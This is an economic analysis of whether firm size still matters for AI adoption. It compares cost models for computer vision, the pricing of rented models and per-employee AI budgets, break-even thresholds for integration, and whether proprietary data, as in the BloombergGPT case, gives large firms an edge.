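Both estimates start from engineering costs and work out which firms should adopt. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, also estimate a scaling law from a fine-tuning experiment, but they calibrate their model to the number of American firms using computer vision in 2023. They project that, as computing gets cheaper, adoption will reach 23% of firms by 2035, and that these firms will employ 60% of workers.

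This 23% is a share of firms twelve years after the starting date, whereas the 23% in *Beyond AI Exposure* is a share of the pay for visual work at 2022 and 2023 costs.

The projection implies that adoption rises steeply with firm size. If 23% of firms employ 60% of workers, the average adopter has about five times as many employees as the average non-adopter. In the Census Bureau's data for late 2025, which cover all kinds of AI, the average adopter was only about twice as large.

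Lashkari and colleagues also ask why AI has a greater advantage over people in some tasks than in others. AI could be better suited to those tasks, or the tasks could involve enough work to justify the fixed cost. Scale accounts for about three-quarters of the variation across tasks in their March 2026 draft, and about 63% in the version posted in May. These figures compare tasks, so they don't measure how much more a large firm gains than a small one.

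Other results differ more between versions. In the March draft, computer vision is projected to raise national output by about 7% by 2075. The figure is 18% in the summary of a talk on the same work, listed on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events site. The adoption forecast is the same in the March and May versions, but it depends on computing costs continuing to fall at their recent pace for a decade.

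### Why the estimates differ

Svanberg et al. and Li et al. use the same list of tasks and IBM project, so most of the difference between 23% and 10.8% comes from cost assumptions.

| | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | $1.77 million plus $243,000 a year | $2.14 million plus $295,000 a year |
| Initial tuning runs | 1 | 1,000 |
| Retrainings a year | 1 | 6 |
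| People labelling each image | Not specified | 8 |
| Part of the task that counts as a saving | All of it | The visual part |
| Required accuracy | The worst that an employer would tolerate | What workers typically achieve |
| Options | Replace people or do nothing | Any degree of automation |
| Worth automating by single firms | 23% | 10.8% |
| Worth automating with one system for the economy | 88% | 99.6% |

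Partial automation can only raise the share worth automating, because it gives firms an extra option. The share still fell by more than half, so the higher costs and stricter accuracy requirements outweighed that effect. The share worth fully automating fell from 23% to 2.4%. The 1,000 tuning runs allow for trial and error in development, which is a plausible correction to a cost model in which training costs a cent. But that assumption might not fit a firm using a modern general model.

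The order reverses when one system serves the whole economy. Fixed costs hardly matter at that scale, so the result depends on how expensive very high accuracy is. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues use, moving from 92% to 99% accuracy requires more than 30 million times as much data, which makes some tasks too expensive at any scale. Li and colleagues' fitted curve instead reaches perfect accuracy at a finite cost, because its constant G is −0.30 even though a loss cannot be negative. That probably helps to explain why almost every task pays off once firms share a system.

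Lashkari and colleagues' forecast is not comparable with either figure, because it counts firms and describes 2035. Because they fit their model to actual adoption, it reflects obstacles and advantages that an engineering budget leaves out, but it cannot identify which of them affect adoption.

The three studies are not independent of one another. Wensu Li and Neil Thompson worked on all of them, and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab funded the first. The studies agree that scale matters a great deal partly because they use versions of the same model.

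### Weaknesses of the method

All three studies apply their models only to computer vision. Language work is more favourable to small firms because language models carry over between settings more easily than vision models, and many firms already hold the emails, manuals and customer chats they would use for fine-tuning. Svanberg and colleagues expect their reasoning to hold for language tasks that depend on specialised knowledge. The thresholds above do not apply to language work that needs no fine-tuning, and they leave open how much of it there is.

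The accuracy estimates go well beyond the evidence. Svanberg and colleagues based their data formula on systems that were at most 95% accurate, but about 40% of the tasks they studied need higher accuracy. Their overall result changed little when they tried formulas from other research, though they acknowledge that the choice of formula can have a substantial effect. Li and colleagues tested up to 650,000 images of everyday objects, and say their curve is valid only within the range of the experiment. Both studies also rely on online surveys that asked workers to estimate error rates, which few of them had probably ever measured.

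The models assign each task the full cost of its own system. A bakery that already had cameras and engineers could also use them to check finished loaves and whether trays are clean. If one team could build a system for three tasks of equal value, the threshold would fall from 152 bakers to 51. The estimated threshold can also be too low, because a single task in the official list may need several systems.

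Basing the engineering cost on one case is a serious weakness, because this cost sets the threshold for most firms. The IBM project involved forecasting demand, not analyzing images. Outside consultants accounted for over 80% of the building cost, so a firm with capable in-house engineers might have paid much less. Svanberg and colleagues tested costs from a fifth of the base figure to double it, but this wide range isn't evidence of what a typical firm pays.

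Finally, the models include only savings on labour. A firm may want a vision system because it catches more defects or can work through the night. Svanberg and colleagues cite a study of AI start-ups in which 98% built products to improve their customers' capabilities, while only half helped customers cut labour costs. For firms with such aims, the size at which building a system pays is lower than the models estimate.

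The authors checked the model against real outcomes. Their measures of exposure and cost-effectiveness explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations between 2010 and 2020, slightly more than any of the earlier measures they compared. This is modest support for the list of tasks, but little evidence about the threshold for firms.

### Predicted and actual adoption

Li and colleagues' prediction that over 99.99% of firms would automate nothing looks implausible beside the surveys. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) summarises a Census Bureau survey in which just under 23% of manufacturing firms had adopted at least one AI technology by 2021. Athreya's *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* (2026) reports that 40% of service firms and 26% of manufacturers in the New York Fed's regional surveys used AI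 in August 2025, up from 25% and 16% a year before.

The surveys, however, measure a much broader kind of adoption, in which a firm counts if its staff draft letters with a chatbot or its accounting software includes an AI feature. Li and colleagues predict only how many firms would pay for a custom vision system to save labour on a single task. A fair test would need a count of firms that had built such systems, which none of these surveys provides.

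Firms' spending suggests that few build AI systems on the scale the cost models assume. The AI budgets executives reported to Baslandze and colleagues imply that a typical large firm would spend about $93,000 on developing or customising systems in 2026, and a typical small one about $3,000. Even the bare-bones system in the MIT researchers' model costs about $288,000 in its first year. Either firms' projects cost far less than the researchers assume, or they are light adjustments to rented systems.

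The nearly flat adoption rates among American firms with fewer than 50 employees support the same conclusion. In these models, almost no firm of that size could afford to build its own system, so nearly all of that use must come from tools others built. The fixed costs of building may still explain part of very large firms' lead. Firms in the manufacturing survey named cost among the main barriers to adoption, along with a lack of skills and clear uses for AI.

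## Does scale still matter when AI is rented rather than built?

Renting makes AI affordable for firms of almost any size, as long as employees can use it in a chat window or in software they already have. If the AI has to work inside the firm's own systems, the firm must also pay to connect it, and a large firm can spread that cost over more work.

### Who pays for training

A frontier model, one of the most capable at its release, costs far more to train than the vision systems in the last section. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts cost estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's computing use and finances. By these estimates, the most expensive single training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. At $300 million, one run would cost a thousand times the median large American firm's expected AI budget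 for 2026.

The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, only about 10% of it on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Among smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12% of it on final runs. Developers who can learn from the leaders therefore still spend well over $100 million a year, before salaries.

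According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year. Together, these rates imply that training costs grow about 3.4 times a year, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5. The tenfold rise since 2023 in Poleg's chart implies that costs only double each year, perhaps because the chart covers only models with a published cost estimate.

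A firm that rents AI pays a small share of the training costs through its subscription. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, so the two companies can spread their training costs over a very large volume of sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.286 billion. Compute and infrastructure therefore took about 55% of revenue.

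The provider also takes on the risk that customers leave, since a customer on a monthly plan can stop paying next month. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70% of them by value.

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, so investors in effect paid part of its customers' bills. By the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was $11.6 billion, more than twice its computing costs of $5.6 billion. At least at Anthropic, cheap AI for small firms no longer depends on that subsidy.

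### What it costs to use a model

Providers charge either a fixed monthly fee per employee (a "seat") or a price per token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The table uses list prices from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's token rates for ChatGPT. The last two columns apply these prices to two invented jobs, an email and a task for an agent, which is a system that works through many steps on its own. The email uses 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and the agent task uses two million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens.

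| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One email | One agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 1.6 cents | $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 2 cents | $25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | 0.4 cents | $5 |

At list prices, a firm with five employees pays the same for each task as a firm with 50,000. In the break-even formula, renting brings F close to zero and leaves c, the marginal cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* relays the point that developers can spread the cost of training a model over many uses, but not the cost of running it.

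The price of AI at a given level of ability has fallen sharply. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that on other tests the yearly fall ranged from ninefold to 900-fold. The fastest falls came in the last year of data, which ended in early 2025, so they may not have lasted. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another.

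The price of the best available model has changed much less. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for Fable 5.1 and cut both prices by a fifth for Fable 5.2. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *AI use is exploding. So are the bills* reports that token prices rose by more than 60% between December 2025 and July 2026. The index behind that figure tracks what customers spend per million tokens, so the rise may partly reflect a move to more expensive models.

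Total AI bills have risen because use has grown faster than prices have fallen (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that running a trillion-parameter model will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, but it does not expect cheaper tokens to make frontier AI available to everyone.

### What firms plan to spend

The survey by Baslandze and colleagues gives the clearest comparison of AI budgets by firm size. It ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and the May 2026 version of the paper uses 734 responses. In the March version, which used slightly more responses, the median firm had 118 employees and 22% of firms were large (500 or more employees).

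| Expected for 2026 | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI spending | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| Median AI spending per employee | $357 | $258 |
| Share of spending on subscriptions, services and training | 65% | 54% |
| Firms expecting to spend nothing | 17% | 6% |
| Firms expecting to spend over $1 million | 1% | 31% |

The median large firm spends 24 times as much on AI as the median small one, but about 28% less per employee. If AI still needed a large fixed outlay, small adopters would have to spend much more per employee than they do. The shares in the third row come from the much smaller follow-up survey, and each differs by one percentage point between the March and May versions.

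The per-employee gap is less certain than it looks because executives' answers fall into bands, and the two medians are the midpoints of the $5,001 to $20,000 and $100,001 to $500,000 bands. A firm with 35 employees in the lower band would count as spending $357 per employee, but it might spend anywhere from $143 to $571.

"Small" also covers firms with up to 499 employees, and businesses with only a few people spend far less. Chase's *Profitability rises, payroll growth steadies, and AI usage expands* (2026) found that most of the small businesses that paid for AI by Chase business card in July 2026 spent no more than $50 that month. About 16% paid for AI this way, while 83% of the roughly 700 owners in a separate Chase survey said they used it. Some owners pay by other means, but many probably use free versions or AI features in software they already had.

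The executives also set their budgets before the sharp rise in agent use during 2026. J.P. Morgan Private Bank describes companies that had spent their annual AI coding budgets before May. If such overruns were mostly at large firms, their $258 figure is now too low and the gap may have closed or reversed.

### How much time a tool must save

A worker earning $48,000, the pay of the bakers in the last section, costs an employer about $69,600 a year with benefits. The median small firm spends $357 per employee, or 0.5% of that. The tool pays for itself if it saves the worker about 11 hours in a 2,080-hour working year, or 12 minutes a week. At the $258 per employee that large firms spend, it needs to save about nine minutes a week.

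This is a low bar, but the calculation leaves out three things:

- Not everyone uses the tool. If a firm spends $357 per employee but only a quarter of the staff use AI, each user costs $1,428 and has to save about 43 hours a year.
- Saved time has to go to something useful. A receptionist who finishes the letters early and then waits for the phone to ring has saved the firm nothing.
- People need time to learn. Ten hours of training cost $334 in pay and benefits, almost as much as a year of the tool, so in the first year the worker would have to save about 21 hours.

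None of the three depends on the number of employees, so the low bar applies to a four-person shop as well as to a 4,000-person chain.

### What renting leaves the firm to pay

A firm that rents a model still has to choose a tool, connect it to internal systems, review security and legal risks, train staff, redesign work and check the output. The costs of these tasks change in different ways as a firm grows, although people often call them all integration and treat them as a fixed cost.

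Checking AI output is mostly a marginal cost. If a person reads every AI-written letter before it goes out, twice as many letters take twice as long to check. Training costs grow roughly with the number of people trained. Large firms therefore have little advantage in either, though they can spread the cost of preparing a course over more employees.

The costs of choosing a tool and reviewing its risks are closer to fixed. A lawyer needs about the same time to read a supplier's terms on customer data whether 20 or 2,000 employees will use the product. The costs of connecting systems and redesigning work fall in between, because a large firm has more systems and more teams to change. The study of American banks discussed earlier likewise allows the cost of connecting systems to grow with the bank's assets.

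Measurements of these costs in dollars are scarce. The executive survey puts training in the same category as subscriptions, and its spending figures probably miss the hours that a firm's own staff spend on choosing tools and changing routines. Surveys do show which costs worry firms. Among companies in the March version that had not invested in AI by the end of 2025, the most common reasons were:

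- 42% thought the technology too immature.
- 36% had a workforce not yet trained to use it.
- 36% had concerns about privacy.
- 33% were unsure what it could do.
- 21% thought it did not apply to their industry.
- 18% found it expensive.

About half as many firms named expense as named training or privacy, which fits the low price of renting. The first and fourth reasons are partly about choosing a tool, since a firm that can't tell whether one works has to spend time finding out. Baslandze and colleagues found that small and large firms gave similar top reasons. This is some evidence against integration being a particular problem for small firms, although resolving it costs more per employee in a small firm. In Chase's survey of small business owners, 60% were concerned about data privacy and security, and only 43% trusted AI with important tasks. Owners who don't trust AI have to check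 its output or keep it away from their most important work.

The break-even formula shows how much these costs could matter. Suppose a seat costs $240 a year, which is the $20 a month at which small businesses typically start, and each worker costs $69,565. If the tool saves a share g of each worker's time and integration costs F a year, the firm breaks even at

n* = F / (g × $69,565 − $240).

The table gives the smallest number of users that covers the cost, for hypothetical values of F.

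| Yearly integration cost | 1% of time saved | 2% of time saved | 5% of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $5,000 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| $50,000 | 110 | 44 | 16 |
| $500,000 | 1,098 | 435 | 155 |

If integration costs nothing, there is no scale threshold. A small office can cover an integration cost of $5,000 a year, but at $500,000 the threshold is back in the hundreds of users unless the tool saves each person a great deal of time. The threshold depends as much on the time saved as on the cost, so a small firm can justify an expensive integration if AI takes over a large part of its work.

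### Minimum contracts, discounts and agent bills

A minimum contract turns a price per seat back into a fixed cost. Suppose a supplier requires at least 50 seats for its business plan, at $30 a month each, or $18,000 a year in total. A firm with 50 employees pays $360 per employee and breaks even if the tool saves 0.5% of their time. A firm with ten employees pays $1,800 per employee and breaks even at 2.6%. The smaller firm can buy individual subscriptions instead, but these may lack the security and record-keeping controls that a clinic or a law office needs.

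Volume discounts are worth much less on ordinary seats than on heavy use. A 20% discount on a $240 annual seat saves $48 a year, or 0.07% of what the worker costs. Large buyers are also better placed to get discounts on heavy use. Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying over $100,000 a year when it filed to sell shares, up from 950 in September 2025, according to Tully. Each pays at least eight times the median small firm's whole AI budget. YipitData (2026), a data company tracking nearly two quadrillion tokens a year, finds that list prices often give an incomplete picture of what customers pay.

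Providers' price lists contain a discount for volume. When a firm sends the same text repeatedly, such as a product manual that goes with every customer question, the provider can store it and charge less for reading it. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for new text and $0.20 for stored text, so reading a 50,000-token manual costs 40 cents the first time and one cent from storage. Providers keep stored text only for a limited time, so a firm with a thousand questions a day gets the low price on almost all of them, while a firm with three a day may pay the full price each time.

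AI agents have made bills larger and less predictable. J.P. Morgan Private Bank describes a shift from charging companies per seat to charging for usage. By some estimates, a software engineer at a firm with an enterprise subscription to Claude could use up to $730 of tokens a month, or $8,760 a year, about 25 times the median small firm's spending per employee. At that rate, a firm with 5,000 such engineers would pay more than $3.5 million a month.

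Use is also very uneven. In June 2026 the top 1% of AI users consumed more than 600 times as many tokens as the median user. If heavy users were spread randomly across firms, a firm with 5,000 users would have about 50 of them, usually between 36 and 64, and could plan its bill. A firm with ten users would have about a 10% chance of having one, who would raise its total use about 60-fold. In practice heavy users cluster in software teams, so a start-up with ten programmers may have a large bill every month, while a firm of ten plumbers would almost never have one.

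Small firms can cap their AI spending with individual subscriptions, which usually have a fixed price and a usage limit. An agent that reaches the limit may stop halfway through a long job.

Large firms have more to gain from managing their AI bills. A company can send easy work to a cheaper model. In July 2026 the leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, cost over 80% less to use than Claude Fable 5, according to J.P. Morgan Private Bank. If sorting work between models cuts the bill by 40%, a firm with 100 engineers, each using $8,760 of AI a year, saves about $350,000 a year, enough to pay someone to run the system. A firm with five engineers saves $17,520, which is too little to cover that salary. Economies of scale therefore exist even when both firms rent their AI.

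### Has the threshold gone, or moved?

One view is that renting removes the scale threshold. The cost models for computer vision support this view, since nearly all visual work becomes worth automating once many firms share a system. The executive survey also supports it, since small firms spend at least about as much per employee as large ones. Baslandze and colleagues describe AI adoption as mostly "renting intangible capital", which a firm can do in small amounts.

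The opposing view is that renting AI moves the scale threshold from training models to integrating them, so small firms can easily get a model but not the uses in which it would be worth most. Survey data give this some support. In Chase's survey, 92% of owners used or considered AI for marketing and content, and 91% for research, analysis and strategy. Both need little more than a person and a chat window. The finance executives at small and large firms reported similar top uses, but large firms had some lead in supply chains, quality control and payments, where AI needs access to stock records, production data or bank systems to help much. Large firms may also lead simply because they have more supply chains to run.

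The two views disagree mainly about who pays for integration. If each firm has to connect AI to its own systems, the cost is fixed and large firms have the advantage. But software companies can make the connection once for all their customers. When a supplier of accounting software adds an AI assistant that is already linked to invoices, a bakery with five employees gets it with the next update. A large company with custom software has to pay for the same work itself. Small firms with standard software may therefore pay less per employee for integration than large firms. AI coding tools should also lower the cost of connecting systems, though a person still has to decide what an agent may see and do.

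Whether scale still matters when AI is rented depends on the task. Renting nearly removes the scale threshold for drafting, translation, market research and small programming jobs, because an employee can paste in everything the model needs and judge the result quickly. The threshold remains for settling insurance claims, reordering stock, or answering customers from their order history. In that work the AI has to read and change the firm's records, mistakes cost money, and someone has to set the permissions and watch for errors.

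Some tasks can fall into either group. A dental practice that wants AI to book appointments may pay a few dollars more a month if its booking software already offers that feature. If the practice keeps its diary in a program that nobody else uses, it needs a developer, and it may have too few appointments to cover the bill.

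## Does proprietary data give large firms an advantage?

A large firm's data can make its AI more accurate than a small rival's. The advantage shrinks as data accumulates, though, and a better general model from a supplier can cancel it. The claim that data favours large firms needs four premises:

- Larger firms generate more data.
- More data makes AI's predictions better.
- Better predictions raise profit.
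- Rivals and AI suppliers cannot get equivalent data.

All four conditions have to hold. A large archive of proprietary data gives a firm no advantage if it doesn't improve predictions, or if competitors can buy equally good predictions from a supplier.

### What the theory predicts

Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues (2019), in *Big Data and Firm Dynamics*, model firms that build up data as an asset. In their model, large firms generate more data and invest more in experiments, so the gap between the largest firms and the rest widens. Small firms that use data well can still overtake older ones if they can finance a period of growth at a loss.

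Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from the fact that data is nonrival, meaning that any number of firms can use the same data at once without using it up. In the simple version of their model,

output = D^η × L,

where D is the data a firm can use, L is its number of workers and η measures how much data matters. Each unit of output adds one unit of data. If firms keep their data to themselves, D grows with a firm's own output, and output per worker rises with size as L^(η/(1−η)). With a hypothetical η of 0.05, a firm with ten times as many workers produces about 13% more per worker.

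If every firm could use all firms' data, and all of it were equally useful to each, D and output per worker would be the same across firms. So in this model, size raises productivity only to the extent that a firm has data that others can't use, or that its own data is more useful to it than other firms' data.

Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data because selling it could help a rival replace them. In their example, each hospital trains skin cancer software on its own patients' images, although software trained on images from every patient in the country could be better. A large hospital network would have an advantage over a small clinic as long as hospitals did not pool their images. Data can also be easier to keep secret than know-how, since a firm can encrypt its data, while engineers take what they know to their next job. Some industries do pool data. Credit bureaus, for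 example, let a small lender see how a borrower has repaid other lenders.

### Do larger firms hold more of the right data?

Firms with more customers usually record more transactions, but an AI system needs data about its particular task. *Is knowledge power?* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) gives the example of x.ai, a start-up whose AI agent arranged meetings by email. Google had a huge amount of data from Gmail, Calendar and Search. According to x.ai's founder, Dennis Mortensen, none of it was useful for this task, because it contained no negotiations between an AI agent and a person. Both companies would have had to collect that data from scratch.

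Some data also helps only the customer it came from. A smart thermostat learns when one household likes the heating on, and data from a million other households adds little. The data makes existing customers less likely to leave, because a new thermostat would have to relearn their habits, but it doesn't help the manufacturer win new ones. In map services, by contrast, every driver's journey improves the traffic predictions for all the others.

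Data also goes out of date, which weakens the advantage of older firms more than that of larger firms. Suppose a firm collects 100 records a year and half of all records lose their relevance each year. After decades, it holds about 200 useful records. A newcomer collecting at the same rate has 175 after three years. But a firm with ten times as many customers collects ten times as many new records, so it keeps a tenfold lead for as long as it stays that much larger.

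### Diminishing returns to data

In many scaling laws, error falls as a power of the amount of data. Researchers usually separate the reducible error, which more data can remove, from the error that no amount of data can remove. If the reducible error is proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.3, ten times as much data roughly halves it (10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.50). The table compares this with a power of −0.5, the square-root rule familiar from statistics.

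| Amount of data | Reducible error, power −0.3 | Reducible error, power −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 32% |
| 100 | 25% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 3% |

When reducible error falls with data to the power of −0.3, each halving takes ten times as much data. A firm with 1,000 times as much data as its rival then has 87% less reducible error, and the first tenfold increase in data accounts for more than half of that reduction. Returns diminish even faster in the vision model described earlier, where halving the error took about 320 times as many images.

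However, a product's usefulness does not always rise in proportion to its accuracy. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, where 90% accuracy may be worth little and the last fraction of a percent is worth a great deal, because rare events such as dust storms can kill people. If all the error were reducible and scaled with data to the power −0.3, going from 90% to 99% accuracy would take about 2,150 times as much data, and going from 90% to 99.99% would take ten billion times as much. A firm with far more data than its rivals could be the only one to make a product that is safe enough to sell. Data therefore favours large firms most where mistakes do serious harm and the difficult cases are rare.

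### Forecasting demand at Amazon

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, measured the returns to data inside one very large company. They used Amazon's retail sales records to test how the accuracy of sales forecasts depends on the number of products, N, and on the number of periods for which a product has been on sale, T. Statistical theory suggests that the relative error should shrink at the rate

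1/√N + 1/√T.

Even in theory, adding products soon helps very little. For a retailer with 10,000 products and 52 weeks of sales for each, weighting the two terms equally gives a sum of 0.010 + 0.139 = 0.149. Ten times as many products would lower that sum by about 5%, while a second year of sales would lower it by 27%.

The contrast was even sharper at Amazon, where forecasts improved as products' sales histories grew longer, but having more products made essentially no difference. Jones and Tonetti, describing an earlier version of the study, reported that a product's forecasts improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it. At that rate, a second year of sales data cuts the forecast error by 29%, and a tenth year cuts it by only 5%.

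Large retailers sell more products than small ones, but the length of a product's history depends on how long the shop has sold it. A family shop that has stocked the same coffee for five years has a longer record of it than a supermarket that introduced it last spring. The finding therefore supports an advantage for established firms more than one for large firms.

The study did not compare Amazon with a small retailer, and its two measures do not include the number of buyers per product, which also affects forecast accuracy. If customers arrive independently, a shop that sells an average of 100 units of a product per week will typically be off by about 10 units, or 10%, even if it forecasts the average perfectly. A chain that sells 10,000 will be off by about 100, or 1%. The chain's percentage error would be smaller even if both used the same software and neither learned anything from its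 data.

Evidence from search engines is mixed. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, cite a 2018 study by Schaefer and colleagues in which search results improved with more data on previous searches, especially personal data. Jones and Tonetti cite Chiou and Tucker (2017), who found little evidence that search engines became less accurate when they kept records for less time. Both results can be true if recent searches are valuable and old ones are not.

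### Better predictions or more sales?

A large firm whose AI predictions are only as accurate as a small firm's would still gain more dollars from them, because it applies them to more sales. Larger dollar gains alone therefore don't show that a large firm has better data.

Suppose that each percentage point of forecast error costs a retailer 0.1% of its sales, through empty shelves and unsold stock. Without AI, every retailer's forecasts are off by 25%. With AI, 10 points of error remain however much data a retailer has. A retailer with $10 million in sales has another 8 points of error, which halve with every tenfold increase in data, and data grows in proportion to sales.

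| Annual sales | Error with AI | Gain as a share of sales | Gain in dollars | Gain with the smallest retailer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 18% | 0.7% | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| $100 million | 14% | 1.1% | $1.1 million | $700,000 |
| $1 billion | 12% | 1.3% | $13 million | $7 million |
| $10 billion | 11% | 1.4% | $140 million | $70 million |

The $100 million retailer gains $1.03 million more than the smallest one. Better forecasts account for $400,000 of that, the only part that is an advantage of data. The other $630,000 comes from applying equally accurate forecasts to more sales, and it would remain if both retailers rented identical forecasts. Jones and Tonetti's example of self-driving cars shows the same effect, since one trained algorithm can drive a single car or a million.

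The percentage gain from more data levels off. No retailer in the example can gain more than 1.5% of sales, and the largest is already close to that limit, so further growth would bring it more dollars but hardly any more accuracy. The data advantage would be larger if the error that data cannot remove were smaller, or if small retailers had too little data for the system to work at all.

Better predictions don't always raise profit, either. A smart TV can collect a lot of data on what people watch, but Hagiu and Wright note that buyers care much more about picture quality and screen size than about recommendations. Competition can also take the gain away. In their model, once both firms have learned all they can, the winner's profit depends on how much better its product is than its rival's. If data improves both products equally, customers get the benefit and neither firm earns more.

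### When a rival with less data can win

The 2020 model by Hagiu and Wright describes an incumbent and an entrant that compete for the same customers in every period and improve their products by learning from the customers they serve. The firm with the higher value of

s + (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ f(N+1) + δ² f(N+2) + …]

wins the customers and keeps them. Here s is the value of the product without any learning, f(N) is the value that learning adds after the firm has won N periods, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next period relative to the current one. The bracket adds up everything the firm would learn if it kept winning, so a firm's future learning counts as well as the data it already has.

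Suppose the two products are equally good without learning. The incumbent has learned all it can, which adds 10 to its product's value. The entrant has no data, but each period of customers adds 2, up to a maximum of 14. With δ = 0.95, the entrant scores about 11.5 against the incumbent's 10 and wins, although its product is worse today. With δ = 0.90, the future counts for less, so the entrant scores 9.4 and the incumbent wins. If the entrant's learning also stopped at 10, it would score 8.6 even with δ = 0.95, and it would win only if its product were at least 1.4 better without learning.

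An entrant that wins in this way first has to sell below cost to make up for its worse product. Farboodi and colleagues set the same condition for small firms to overtake large ones. The obstacle for a small firm with a better algorithm may therefore be raising money rather than getting data.

The model assumes that each firm learns only from its own customers, but rivals often have other ways to catch up. Hagiu and Wright give several examples:

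- Competitors can copy an improvement they can see, such as a new design feature in software. They cannot easily copy a better way of assigning calls in a call centre, because it happens out of sight.
- VAAK, a Japanese start-up that detects shoplifting, trained its system on 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage. Other start-ups could obtain similar footage fairly easily.
- Speech-recognition software once had to learn each user's voice. Systems trained on existing databases now need little or no training for a new speaker, so many companies can offer the service.
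- TikTok's data on its users' preferences has no good substitute, which makes its recommendations much harder to match.

Data sharing would weaken a large firm's advantage, but the two theories differ on how much customers would gain. Jones and Tonetti find that letting many firms use the same data could bring large benefits. Hagiu and Wright show that a rule forcing the incumbent to share can harm customers, because an entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to offer low prices now. In their model, this harm occurs only when the entrant's own product is already strong, though not strong enough to win without the data.

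### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, tested the value of its archive in 2023 by training a language model on it. The company had collected and curated financial documents for forty years (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023, *BloombergGPT*). The researchers combined 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text, and trained a 50-billion-parameter model on 569 billion of those tokens. They expected a specialised model to do better on Bloomberg's financial work than a general one.

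Articles and analysis by Bloomberg's staff made up only 0.7% of the whole collection. Web pages made up 82% of the financial half, and most of the rest was outside news, company filings and press releases. Bloomberg's advantage came more from choosing and cleaning the documents than from owning exclusive information.

BloombergGPT beat earlier general models on financial tasks by wide margins. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on open financial language models, puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million, for 650,000 hours of chip time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg published its results. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) later compared the July versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 with Bloomberg's published scores on public financial tests. The last column shows smaller models trained for each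 task.

| Task (score out of 100) | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and social media posts | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions about company accounts | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

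GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, although OpenAI had not built it for finance. On the fifth, finding names, an older general model called GPT-NeoX did as well as BloombergGPT. The researchers think the two OpenAI models they tested may have won because they were larger. A company that paid for access to GPT-4 would have had a better tool for most of these tasks without paying to train a model.

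The comparison does not fully test the value of proprietary data. BloombergGPT's scores came from Bloomberg's own paper, so the models may have received different instructions. Bloomberg also ran internal tests, which it considered closest to its intended uses, but outsiders could not repeat them. The model could, for example, write queries in Bloomberg's own query language, which would be worth more to Bloomberg than a high score on a public test.

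The archive did give Bloomberg a lead over models of the same generation. On the questions about company accounts, BloombergGPT scored 43, while three earlier general models scored between 28 and 36. But progress in general models raised scores more than the archive did. According to Yu and colleagues, any company can either pay the high fixed costs of training and data or wait until general systems are accurate enough. For most of these public tasks, Bloomberg would have had almost no wait.

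### Fine-tuning on company data, or retrieving from it

A firm can use its data without training a language model from scratch. It can fine-tune an existing model on that data, or it can use retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged. In retrieval, software searches the company's documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the request, so the model can use them in its answer.

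Training on closely matched examples can improve a model's performance on a specific task. The task-specific models in the table beat GPT-4 by 9 points on headlines and by 26 points on finding names. Li, Chan and colleagues also tested how well models identify relations between names in company filings, such as which company employs whom. The fine-tuned model scored 56 and GPT-4 scored 47. On questions about company accounts, however, GPT-4 beat the fine-tuned model. General models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the task-specific models' leads may have narrowed.

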